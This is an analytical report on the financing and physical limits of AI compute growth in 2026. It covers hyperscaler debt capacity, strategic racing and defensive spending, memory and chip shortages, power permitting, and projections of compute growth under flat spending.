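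How soon the hyperscalers will have to replace their chips is uncertain. The investor Michael Burry has argued that chips stay useful for less time than companies assume. FactSet estimates that lives of three to four years, instead of five to six, would raise depreciation significantly. Recent rental prices support the longer estimate. Oracle renewed or resold every GPU contract that expired in its latest quarter at a price 20% higher than before, and most of the chips under those contracts were at least four years old. But scarcity explains part of that price. Old chips would probably lose value quickly if demand weakened, which is also when the companies would most need to borrow.

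This affects the debt estimate too, because EBITDA doesn't subtract the cost of replacing chips. A company that has to replace a large part of its chips every six years can't use as much of its EBITDA to repay lenders as a software company can, unless it is willing to shrink. Rating agencies may therefore tolerate less debt relative to EBITDA as chips become a larger share of the hyperscalers' assets, and a limit of 1.5 times EBITDA would then be too high.

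## Would companies keep spending for strategic reasons if revenue fell short?

If recent trends continue, the four largest spenders could keep borrowing until roughly late 2028 before their net debt exceeded 1.5 times EBITDA. But a company that expected a poor return would normally stop spending well before its lenders stopped lending. It might still accept a poor return from AI products if it hoped to reach AGI first, feared losing its existing business, or had a government willing to share the cost.

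### The value of being first

Suppose the first company to build AGI earned an extra $2 trillion a year, about a thirtieth of what the world's workers earn, until its rivals caught up. Another $200 billion of spending that ordinary AI sales will never repay is still worthwhile if it raises the company's chance of being first by enough:

required increase in chance = cost ÷ (winner's payoff − loser's payoff)

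If the lead lasts ten years and the winner takes all the profits, the prize is worth about $12.3 trillion today, with future profits discounted at 10% a year. The $200 billion then has to raise the company's chance of winning by only 1.6 percentage points to break even. The table shows how that requirement rises when the lead is shorter or the winner takes only part of the profits. It assumes five competitors, with the four losers splitting whatever the winner doesn't take, and equal profits for all five once the lead ends.

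| Length of lead | Winner takes all | Winner takes 60% | Winner takes 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 1.6 points | 3.3 points | 6.5 points |
| Three years | 4 points | 8 points | 16 points |
| One year | 11 points | 22 points | 44 points |
| Six months | 21 points | 42 points | 84 points |

The requirement is higher than it looks, because AGI may not arrive in time to matter. If the company puts the chance of that at 30%, then with a three-year lead and no sharing, the $200 billion must add about 13 points to its chance of winning when AGI does arrive in time. For one of five evenly matched companies, that means going from 20% to about 33%. If all five spend another $200 billion, none of them improves its chance.

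Economists often model this kind of contest by making each competitor's chance of winning equal to its share of total spending. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a model from the same family as its main example. With n equal competitors, total spending comes to (n − 1)/n of the expected prize. A three-year lead is worth about $5 trillion if AGI arrives. The 30% chance of that happening makes the expected prize $1.5 trillion, so five companies would together spend $1.2 trillion competing for it. With a one-year lead, they would spend only about $440 billion. Racing can therefore justify a lot of unprofitable spending, but the amount is limited and depends heavily on how fast rivals can catch up.

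Competition also weakens a common argument for waiting. Suppose a $100 billion data center will turn out to be worth either $160 billion or $60 billion, with equal chances, and the company will learn which in a year. Building now has an expected profit of $10 billion. Waiting, and building only if the data center will be worth $160 billion, has an expected profit of $30 billion. But the risk that a rival takes the opportunity first makes waiting less valuable, and the company should build now if it thinks the chance of that is above two-thirds.

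*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) applies this reasoning to AGI. In Tan's model, whoever deploys AGI second gets almost nothing, so companies deploy it even when they expect a loss on average. The model assumes this winner-takes-all prize instead of deriving it, and Tan finds that making the winner share enough of the prize removes the incentive to deploy too early. Because the model covers deploying AGI, not buying chips, it supports the claim that companies would spend for strategic reasons much better than it supports any particular amount of spending.

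### How long would a lead last?

The leading AI companies seem to have only a short lead today. In July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a lower-cost model, and AI shares fell as they had after DeepSeek's release in 2025, according to Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026). Investors apparently worried that cheap imitations would limit what the leaders could charge.

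But OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate roughly quadrupled in the first nine months of 2026, even though cheaper models were available throughout. Many customers evidently pay extra for the best model, but which lab has the best model keeps changing. Zvi attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the summer to a period when its rivals had better models. This gives labs a good reason to keep their models close to the best, but it is little evidence that the first lab to take the lead would gain a lasting advantage.

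AGI could make the market winner-take-most. If a lab's AI greatly sped up the lab's own research, its lead might grow, and rivals would struggle to copy systems they couldn't see. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models racing AI companies whose new capabilities earn profits and become visible to rivals only after a delay. A leader that kept its best system private would give up revenue for a while in exchange for a longer lead. The winner-take-most argument depends on something like this happening, because the present market doesn't support it.

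Mark Zuckerberg's position fits the argument poorly. Fortune (2026) reported that in an August essay he defended open-source AI and warned against concentrated control of superintelligence. He might still have a strategic reason, though a defensive one, because open models reduce what the leading labs can charge and Meta is trying to catch up with them.

### Protecting an existing business

A company may also spend on AI to keep the customers it already has. Suppose companies A and B each earn $100 billion a year from search. Adding AI costs $40 billion a year and brings in $10 billion of new revenue, for a net cost of $30 billion. If only one of them adds AI, it takes users worth $50 billion a year from the other. Their yearly profits, in billions of dollars, are:

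| | B holds back | B spends |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 100, B 100 | A 50, B 120 |
| A spends | A 120, B 50 | A 70, B 70 |

A earns $20 billion more by spending, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore spend, and each earns $30 billion less than if both had held back. AI revenue covers only a quarter of the cost, but neither company gains by stopping alone. Even if AI revenue fell to zero, the net cost to each would be $40 billion, less than the $50 billion at stake, so in this case both would keep spending regardless of AI revenue.

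The incentive to keep spending still depends on cost, though. If the AI bill grew 70%, to $68 billion, the net cost would be $58 billion, and each company would do better to stop even if the other continued. The profit at risk limits how much defensive spending is worthwhile, and capex growing 70% a year would soon exceed that limit.

The incentives change if the company that spends gains less than its rival loses, perhaps because many of the lost users go to a third company. Suppose it gains only $20 billion of the $50 billion its rival loses. With the original net cost of $30 billion, A should now do whatever B does. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern in a race where developing the technology risks a disaster that ends all profits. When that risk is high relative to the gain from going further, each company wants to stop only if its rival does.

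How quickly companies can stop spending depends on how soon each sees what its rivals are doing. Hyperscalers publish their capex plans every quarter, so rivals would learn of a cut within months. If they are spending mainly to keep up with one another, one large cut could lead to several. So if the fund managers who expect at least one hyperscaler to cut are right, total spending may fall by more than that company's cut.

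Google is probably the best real example of defensive spending. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google's search revenue grew 19% in the first quarter of 2026, 17% in the second and 12% in the third, and attributes the slowdown to Google's own AI answers replacing pages of links. If Google withheld those answers, users might get them from ChatGPT instead. The harm to search revenue is uncertain, though, because in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) presented the second quarter's growth as a benefit of AI.

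Google Search brought in $63.35 billion of revenue in the third quarter, or about $253 billion a year at that rate. If 40% of that is profit, search earns Google about $100 billion a year, roughly half of its planned capex for 2026. Defending search could justify spending that much only if Google would otherwise lose the whole business and every dollar of capex helped prevent that loss.

Most AI spending probably doesn't protect companies' existing businesses. *AI for AI* (2026), which models investment in power supply for data centers, shows that owning valuable capacity isn't enough reason to add more, because new capacity lowers the revenue from existing capacity. Similarly, once Google has enough chips to answer every search with AI, another data center does little to protect search. To be worth building, it has to earn back its cost from cloud customers or improve Google's chance of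 reaching AGI.

### Governments as funders

National rivalry gives governments a reason to support unprofitable AI spending. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (2025), a position paper, describes countries adding computing capacity even where its near-term purpose is unclear. In November 2026, President Trump pressed Nvidia to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and called him essential to America's lead over China, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026).

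The American government has provided little money so far. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites a February estimate that the government had committed about $10 billion for stakes in companies, mostly for a tenth of Intel. The four largest spenders' capex adds up to that much in about five days. Even the $8.9 billion for Intel came from existing programs, including $5.7 billion in grants that the government had awarded but not yet paid, according to International Business Times' *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026).

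Trump has also said he considered a government stake in Nvidia. If the government bought existing shares, the money would go to Nvidia's shareholders and wouldn't pay for any chips. Mint reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed giving the government 5% of the company so that the public could share in its growth.

Sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of states, could provide more money. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic and is a partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data-center program. Gulf funds hold around $5 trillion. If they moved another 2% of that into AI each year, they would supply about $100 billion annually, or about a sixth of the yearly shortfall that the five hyperscalers would have by the third quarter of 2027 if recent trends continued. But these funds also want a return, and low oil prices would leave them with less to invest.

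Public guarantees could matter more, because a government can promise to cover far more debt than it expects to pay. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief suggested a federal backstop for chip financing and then withdrew the idea. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout and argued that other American labs would replace one that failed. His argument is strong, because a government that wants its country to lead in AI doesn't have to rescue any particular company, and chips remain usable after their owner goes bankrupt.

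Governments can also help less directly. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, criticize a bill that would speed up data-center construction and a decision by the securities regulator that effectively exempted some data-center debt from its rules. They acknowledge that the bill doesn't explicitly commit taxpayers to a rescue. Such measures could make data centers cheaper to build and their debt easier to sell, but investors would still have to provide the money. Horowitz, writing from the political right in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, objects to a rescue. These opinion pieces aren't evidence of how Congress would vote, but they suggest that a guarantee would have opponents in both parties. A rescue seems more likely after a crash than before one, and by then it would be too late to keep compute growing.

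### What executives say they would do

Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said on a July 2024 earnings call that the danger of investing too little was "dramatically greater" for Alphabet than that of investing too much, as Fierce Network reports. He added that failing to invest enough to be at the front "has a much more significant downside," according to the NZ Herald.

In September 2025, Zuckerberg said on the *Access* podcast that misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side," as Windows Central reports. He also conceded that AI might be a bubble and mentioned companies that had overbuilt and collapsed, leaving valuable assets behind.

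These statements are weak evidence of what either company would do under pressure. They are easy to make, and they can reassure employees and discourage rivals, who might hold back if they believed that Meta would never stop. Both men also spoke in much easier conditions. Alphabet's capex was $13.2 billion in the quarter Pichai was discussing, about a quarter of its present level. Meta's free cash flow was $10.63 billion in the third quarter of 2025 but negative a year later.

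What companies give up to keep spending is better evidence of their commitment. In October 2026, Meta went ahead with its share sale days after its shares fell 7%. The next day it enlarged the plan to $97.5 billion, according to Reuters' *Meta eyes record $97.5 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026). Meta has also committed to about $825 billion of future spending, mostly on AI infrastructure and cloud computing. Selling new shares reduces the percentage of Meta that each existing shareholder owns, so Zuckerberg was accepting a smaller stake in the company. The sale doesn't show what he would do if nobody wanted the shares.

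### Meta in 2022 and the telecoms bust

Zuckerberg has cut planned spending before. In October 2022, Meta forecast capex of $34 billion to $39 billion for 2023, while its revenue was falling and it was losing billions on virtual reality. Its shares fell about 25% in a day. Two weeks later it lowered the top of the range to $37 billion and announced 11,000 job cuts. In February 2023 it lowered the forecast again, to between $30 billion and $33 billion, and it spent about $28 billion that year.

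Neither shareholders nor lenders could have forced this cut, because Zuckerberg controlled a majority of the votes and Meta still had more than $18 billion of free cash flow in 2022. Some of the saving came from a cheaper data-center design, but the timing suggests that the share price mattered too. A founder with voting control can still care how investors react, particularly when employees receive much of their pay in shares.

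Mark Zuckerberg did protect the project he cared about most, letting the virtual-reality division's operating loss rise from $13.7 billion in 2022 to $16.1 billion in 2023. A defender of the strategic view could fairly say that AI now has the same protection. But AI is also most of Meta's capital budget, so Meta could hardly make a large cut to capex without cutting AI. Meta also needs outside buyers for its shares, which it did not in 2022.

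The telecoms boom of the late 1990s is the better test of spending that has outgrown its funding. Companies laid fiber-optic cable because they believed internet traffic was doubling every few months, when it was doubling about once a year. European mobile operators also spent defensively. They paid about £22.5 billion for third-generation licenses in Britain in 2000 and about €50 billion in Germany, partly because an operator without a license risked losing its existing customers.

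BT, one of the British winners, ended up with debts approaching £30 billion. In 2001, it raised £5.9 billion from shareholders and spun off its mobile business, the business it had bought the license to protect. In the United States, telecoms investment roughly halved within about three years of its peak in 2000, even though internet traffic kept growing. Strong demand and an urgent strategic reason to invest were not enough to sustain spending.

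State support didn't restore the growth either. In late 2002, the French government offered a €9 billion credit line to France Télécom, which it controlled. The company owed almost €70 billion. The offer helped it regain lenders' confidence, but it still cut investment as part of its recovery plan.

The hyperscalers are in a much stronger position than the telecoms companies were. Their debts are smaller relative to earnings, and customers are using most of their chips, whereas most of the new fiber lay unused. These differences make a collapse less likely, but investment can still fall sharply while demand is rising, which is the main lesson for compute forecasts.

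### How investors have treated the spending

In 2025, investors preferred AI spending that came with visible AI revenue. When Meta, Alphabet and Amazon raised their capex plans that October, Meta's shares fell about 11% in a day, Alphabet's rose about 3% and Amazon's rose almost 10%. Alphabet and Amazon rent computing power to customers and could point to growing cloud revenue, while Meta has no comparable cloud business. International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026) describes the same preference.

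A year later, Alphabet's shares had their worst day since the company listed in 2004, falling about 13% after its third-quarter results even though Google Cloud's revenue had doubled, according to TechCentral.ie's *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending*. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together lost $900 billion of market value that day, according to Business Standard. Slower search growth contributed to Alphabet's fall, so investors weren't reacting only to capex.

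So far, the companies still plan to spend heavily. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, reports that Meta said it expected "to continue investing aggressively" but declined to give a 2027 capex forecast. Alphabet still expects its capex to rise significantly in 2027. Subhani (2026), in *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising*, thinks demand for chips and data centers will sustain the boom. The rating agency Moody's agrees about demand and forecasts that the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave will spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, up from about $800 billion in 2026, according to World Journal's *美科技巨擘AI支出明年衝破1兆美元*.

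It is too early to conclude that the companies are ignoring investors. Meta took more than three months to make its largest spending cut after its shares fell in 2022, and the companies will next update their plans early in 2027. AI shares also recovered quickly from earlier drops in 2026, so executives may reasonably have expected this one to pass.

### How much longer could spending grow?

Strategic motives can change how much of their borrowing capacity companies are willing to use, but they don't make lenders provide more. On recent trends, cautious companies that stopped at net debt of 1.0 times EBITDA could keep up compute growth for about 1.5 years, while companies willing to sacrifice their credit ratings for AGI could go to 2.5 times and continue for about three years. In the extra year and a half, yearly compute purchases would grow by another factor of three to four, which is a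 large difference for a forecast of AI progress.

The contest calculation gives a limit at about the same time. On recent trends, the five hyperscalers' capex would exceed their operating cash flow by about $1.2 trillion over the two years from the third quarter of 2026. That matches what five companies would spend competing for a three-year AGI lead. Later AI sales will recover some of this money, so losses would take longer to reach $1.2 trillion. If executives expected only a one-year lead, or a lower chance of AGI, they should stop sooner.

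Companies can maintain their present level of spending for strategic reasons much longer than they can keep increasing it. If they held capex steady, even fairly slow growth in their older businesses would raise operating cash flow to match it within a few years, and they could then keep buying chips for defensive reasons without outside funding.

Smaller companies have much less room to keep spending if revenue falls short. By November 25, the yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 had risen to almost 18%, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. If new loans carried that rate, repaying $10 billion borrowed for chips over five years would cost about $3.2 billion a year, compared with $2.5 billion at the 8.5% that Anthropic's unprotected lenders accepted. CoreWeave has strong strategic reasons to keep expanding, but at that rate it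 would need considerably more rent from each chip.

Moody's warns that higher financing costs could eventually slow investment if cash flow keeps falling behind, starting with the companies that have the least financial flexibility. Hyperscalers could place the orders that those companies drop, but they would be raising the extra money in a worse market. The cost of insuring Alphabet's and Oracle's debt has reached record highs, and Anthropic's shares have traded well below their $83 offer price.

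## Do chips, memory and power run short before money does?

While CoreWeave faced very high borrowing costs in November 2026, Nvidia still could not make enough chips to fill its orders. Money and hardware can both be scarce, but a revenue gap slows compute growth only if money is the tighter limit. A calculator on a Stanford course page expresses the general idea as:

growth in supply = min(chips, memory, energy, network)

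Money can limit compute growth too, as chips, memory and power can. Suppose there is enough memory for compute purchases to double in a year, and buyers have enough money to purchase 2.5 times as much at current prices. They would bid prices up by 25%, so their whole budget would pay for only a doubling. If lenders then withdrew a fifth of the budget, prices would fall back and purchases would still double. Only a larger cut would slow compute growth.

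### Epoch AI's ranking in 2024

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run each physical limit would allow by 2030.

| Limit | Available to one training run by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, single campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, several US sites linked together | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 20–400 million H100e | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
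| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (small pieces of text or other data) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Unavoidable delays in each training step | n/a | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first, followed by chip manufacturing, and judged a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP feasible. To estimate the power for such a run, it started from Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 Meta model whose training cluster needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI assumed that chips would become four times as energy-efficient, that less precise arithmetic would halve the power needed, and that training would last three times as long:

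27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 gigawatts

That is about three times the capacity of all OpenAI's data centers at the end of 2025. Power is limited partly by money but mostly by time, since a company willing to pay for new power stations could get much more power if it planned three to five years ahead. Epoch AI put the cost of power infrastructure at around 40% of the cost of the GPUs it supplies, so a cluster with $200 billion of GPUs would need another $80 billion for power.

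### What ran short in 2026

Memory has run short before power. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging, the step that joins memory and processor, was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. HBM then replaced it and will probably remain the main bottleneck through 2027. This is consistent with the 2024 ranking, which was about 2030 and already listed packaging and memory as the obstacles to making more chips.

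Extra money helps less with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) than with processors. The four leading American chip designers used only about 11% of the world's most advanced processor wafers in 2024 and 2025, so they could get more by outbidding phone makers. But Epoch AI (2026) found that AI chips consumed over 90% of HBM production in 2025, which leaves hardly anyone to outbid. Until new factories open, higher bids mostly raise the price. AI companies can still outbid other industries for other kinds of memory. In June, trade associations for carmakers, medical-device manufacturers and others asked the Trump administration to address the memory shortage, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* (2026).

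SK Hynix, the second-largest memory maker, expects the shortage to last through 2030. Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* that the company has long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity. The forecast is somewhat self-serving, because customers who fear a shortage sign contracts sooner, but the contracts are good evidence that supply is tight. Factories also take years to build. One $13 billion SK Hynix plant will not open until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026).

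SK Hynix has plenty of money to expand. Its third-quarter operating profit was about 80% of revenue, and it plans to return 100 trillion won ($75 billion) to shareholders, partly from one-off investment gains. It is spending at least 40 trillion won on capacity this year. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines.

The shortage exists partly because suppliers doubt the demand will last. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, the compute researcher Lennart Heim explains that a chip manufacturer such as TSMC can't afford to build factories that customers don't fill. Makers of gas turbines, which many new data centers need for power, are also wary after a decade of flat sales. The revenue gap may already be slowing compute growth by making suppliers cautious, even though buyers still have money.

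Chips are also in short supply. In November, Nvidia reported that demand still exceeded supply and raised its forecast of revenue growth for the next fiscal year from about 70% to 75%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia attributed the increase to stronger demand and to extra manufacturing capacity it expects to secure. That capacity would do little for its sales if its customers were short of money.

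### Power and the Texas pause

Money is less useful against political opposition. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas paused new grid connections for a first batch of large projects while the state audited data centers. On September 21, he also told the environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centers (Mondaq, *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting*, 2026). Companies had asked to connect an estimated 474 gigawatts (Walton, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*, 2026).

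That figure greatly overstates the shortage. It is more than five times the Texas grid's record demand, and the chair of the state's utility commission expects much of it never to arrive (Kern, 2026, *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*). Companies sometimes request connections in several places for one project.

The environmental regulator resumed its reviews in mid-November, and the first permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project. Grid connections are handled separately, and the grid operator scheduled its audit findings for December 10, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November and takes office in January, has promised an immediate moratorium until legislators write stricter rules, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center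 permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

The pause has probably delayed little compute so far. Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings at its Abilene campus by September, and Kern finds that the projects going ahead tend to have their own power supply. Given construction times, a long moratorium would mainly reduce the capacity due to open in 2028 and later. Companies could build in other states, but according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), constraints from grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition are tightening across the country.

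### Longer projects and cautious investors

In 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that compute growth would slow because larger projects take longer. A lab can buy tens of thousands of GPUs in about half a year, but a data center costing several billion dollars takes one to two years to build. Once a lab needs around $300 billion of compute, somebody may have to build a new chip factory, which takes four to five years. Edelman and Ho estimate that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time, which is the time between planning a new AI model and deploying it.

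Edelman and Ho expect longer lead times to slow growth because investors will pay for one stage of hardware, see what it earns, and then decide about the next. The delay would matter much less if investors ordered several generations at once. In mid-2025, OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, a company would build a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Edelman and Ho estimate that longer lead times would push that to around 2035.

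A simple calculation, not theirs, separates the two causes of the delay. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes about 1.8 tenfold increases, so the lead time is 1.8 years longer at the end than at the start. If investors pay in n equal stages and wait for results after each one, the extra waiting adds up to:

total delay = 1.8 years × (n + 1) / 2

| Number of stages | Delay if each tenfold adds a year | Date of the trillion-dollar cluster | Delay if each tenfold adds four months |
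|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 years | 2032 | 0.6 years |
| 2 | 2.7 years | 2033 | 0.9 years |
| 4 | 4.5 years | 2035 | 1.5 years |
| 6 | 6.3 years | 2037 | 2.1 years |

Four stages, each an almost threefold increase, give Edelman and Ho's date. In that case, slower construction accounts for 1.8 years of the delay and investors' caution for the other 2.7. The last column uses a smaller increase in lead times, which Edelman and Ho also consider plausible.

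So far, investors have committed money sooner than the argument assumes. OpenAI's compute spending roughly tripled in 2026, and Anthropic signed $901 billion of commitments long before it could know what most of that compute would earn. Labs have also found ways around long lead times. xAI built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days, and Anthropic later rented the whole site. Even if a lab's total compute grew more slowly, Edelman and Ho thought its training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, because the lab could shift compute from other uses.

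The argument could still matter later in the decade. If investors became cautious in 2028, they would start waiting for results, and at the scale reached by then, each wait might last several years.

### How scarcity changes the finances

Part of the growth in capex buys no extra compute because component prices have risen. Higher prices account for about $25 billion of Microsoft's $190 billion capex outlook, according to Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*. Without them, the same equipment would have cost about $165 billion, so Microsoft was paying about 15% more for it. Meta raised its 2026 capex range by $10 billion for the same reason.

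Further price increases are likely. Nvidia has been absorbing higher costs to honor existing orders but plans to revise its prices in its next fiscal year. Its gross margin is about 75%, so it spends about $25 to produce $100 of sales. Memory made up 63% of the cost of AI chips' components in late 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, so it accounts for at most about $16 of that $25. If memory prices doubled and Nvidia passed on the full increase, its prices would rise by up to 16%. An expected 30% improvement in price-performance would then shrink to about 12%.

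Scarcity also helps companies that already own chips. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, citing the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that between January and October 2026, rents rose 160% for Nvidia's H200 chips, 120% for the newer B200 and 35% for the older H100. Rents for all the models the firm tracked were 9% to 143% higher than if they had declined steadily over a six-year chip life.

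The H100 figure is uncertain. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that the rental price rose 22% in a month, to $3.28 an hour in early September. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, while the typical advertised price was $3.53. That 29% difference is nearly as large as the whole year's rise. The increases for the newer chips are too large to be explained by such a difference between price measures.

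High rents make lending safer by raising the resale price of chips. Suppose a company bought $10 billion of chips three years ago and still owes $6 billion. If the chips lose value evenly over six years, they are now worth $5 billion, so a lender who had to sell them would lose $1 billion. If high rents raised that price by 20%, to $6 billion, the lender would lose nothing. But this protection disappears if the shortage ends, and new factories could end it even if demand for AI stays strong.

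Physical delays can also make investors more nervous. If $10 billion of chips with a six-year life sit idle for six months because a building isn't ready, their owner loses about $830 million of their value and pays another $425 million in interest at 8.5%. Ganglani attributes the fall in AI shares partly to bottlenecks in data-center construction. In late October, SK Hynix's shares were down by just over half from their mid-year peak, although the company had just reported record profits.

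### Which limit binds in late 2026?

Across the industry, memory and chips appear to be the tightest limits, consistent with Epoch AI's conclusion that financing isn't the immediate constraint on frontier compute. Power and permits limit particular sites, and money already limits some weaker companies. The panel introduction in The Information that called capital the main bottleneck was sponsored content, and the speakers came from companies that depend on outside funding. One of them, Lambda's finance chief, called matching construction to demand "less of a capital problem and more of a choreography problem."

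Nvidia's guarantees are better evidence that some buyers lack money. Its maximum exposure has reached $118 billion, including $105 billion of credit support for an Ohio campus that will serve OpenAI. Nvidia would have had little reason to take that risk if lenders had accepted OpenAI's own credit.

Rents alone can't show whether money has become the tighter limit. If buyers couldn't finance new chips while customers still wanted AI, existing chips would stay scarce and rents would stay high. The lack of financing would instead show up in fewer orders for chipmakers.

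| Tightest limit | Rents for existing chips | Orders and prices for new chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and memory | High | Sold out, with rising prices |
| Power and buildings | High | Delivered chips wait for sites |
| Money | High | Cancelled orders and falling prices |
| Customers' demand for AI | Falling | Cancelled orders and falling prices |

The evidence in late 2026 mostly matches the first row. Other signs of tighter money would be finished data centers standing empty because their owners couldn't afford chips, or memory buyers asking to get out of their long-term agreements. A capex cut would be a sign of tighter money only if the company blamed financing. When Microsoft spent less than forecast in the third quarter, it blamed late deliveries. Training compute can also fall for unrelated reasons, as it may have when OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in 2026 over safety concerns.

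If Nvidia's customers ran short of money, its chip shipments would probably be among the last figures to change. Nvidia has committed to buy $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, $203 billion of it in the fiscal year that starts in early 2027. It would still owe its suppliers, so it would have good reason to cut prices or guarantee more of its customers' debts before it cut production.

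## If spending stopped growing, how fast would compute still grow?

If Nvidia's customers ran short of money, they would be more likely to stop raising their budgets than to stop buying chips. Each year's purchases would still add to the chips already running, so compute would keep growing for years, though much more slowly than it has recently.

### From flat spending to a growing stock

Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the world's AI chips tripled in 2025, which means two-thirds of it was added that year. If companies spent the same amount the next year and each dollar bought 30% more computing power, their purchases would add 87% to the total (2/3 × 1.3), making it about 1.9 times as large. If spending stayed flat after that, purchases would still grow 30% a year because of better chips, but they would be a shrinking share of the total, so its growth would slow toward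 1.3 times a year.

If the stock starts at 1, spending changes once to a fraction s of its old level, and no chips retire:

stock after t years = 1 + s × (2/3) × (1.3 + 1.3² + … + 1.3^t)

The table also shows what happens if owners retire chips after five years, assuming that the stock had tripled every year before spending changed.

| Case | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Stock after five years |
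|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat spending, no chips retired | 1.87 times | 1.60 times | 1.49 times | 1.43 times | 1.39 times | 8.8 |
| Flat spending, chips retired after five years | 1.86 times | 1.59 times | 1.47 times | 1.39 times | 1.30 times | 7.9 |
| Spending halved, no chips retired | 1.43 times | 1.39 times | 1.37 times | 1.35 times | 1.34 times | 4.9 |
| Spending halved, chips retired after five years | 1.43 times | 1.38 times | 1.34 times | 1.28 times | 1.17 times | 3.9 |

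If the stock of compute kept tripling every year, it would be 243 times as large after five years, so even the best case in the table is a severe slowdown. But the stock still grows every year, even if companies halve their spending.

Retiring chips makes little difference at first because few of them are old. In the fifth year, owners retire everything they bought in the last year of the boom. If spending has halved, the stock grows only 17% that year, and growth then returns to 30%. This cautiously assumes that chips last five years, since Alphabet's servers generally last six.

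Operational compute would slow later than spending, because data centers that companies had already started would keep opening after budgets stopped rising.

### How fast do chips improve?

The 30% rate is at the low end of recent estimates. Epoch AI's newer estimate is 49% a year with an adjustment for inflation and 45% without it. The 45% rate is the better one to use for a budget that stays flat in ordinary dollars. At that rate, the stock in the first row would grow 12.6-fold over five years instead of 8.8-fold.

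The gain in a single year can be far from the average. Chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more than those bought in 2024. In the first year of flat spending, the stock would grow by a factor of 1.8 with the smaller gain and 2.3 with the larger.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that performance in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for AI, doubles every 1.43 years, while release prices double about every five years. Together, these rates imply that performance per dollar improves by about 41% a year. Some earlier studies found performance growing 26 to 37 percentage points a year more slowly, which Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute partly to the weight those studies gave to rarely used chips.

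The same paper gives a much lower growth rate for memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory. Bandwidth doubles every 3.3 to 3.4 years, and after accounting for rising prices, bandwidth per dollar improves about 7% a year. This could hold back inference, which is often limited by memory bandwidth. But Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. That measure includes communication between chips as well as memory, so 7% is probably too low for whole systems.

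Memory prices are a more immediate concern. Evertiq (2026) reports that the market-research firm TrendForce expects contract prices for high-bandwidth memory to rise 70% to 140% in 2027. Deloitte estimates that hyperscalers will spend about 30% of their 2026 data-center investment on memory of all kinds. If all of that memory became 70% more expensive, the same equipment would cost 21% more, and a 30% improvement in price-performance would shrink to 7%. With a 140% rise, a dollar would buy 8% less computing power than the year before. These figures are pessimistic because high-bandwidth memory is only part of that memory spending and some contracts cap prices.

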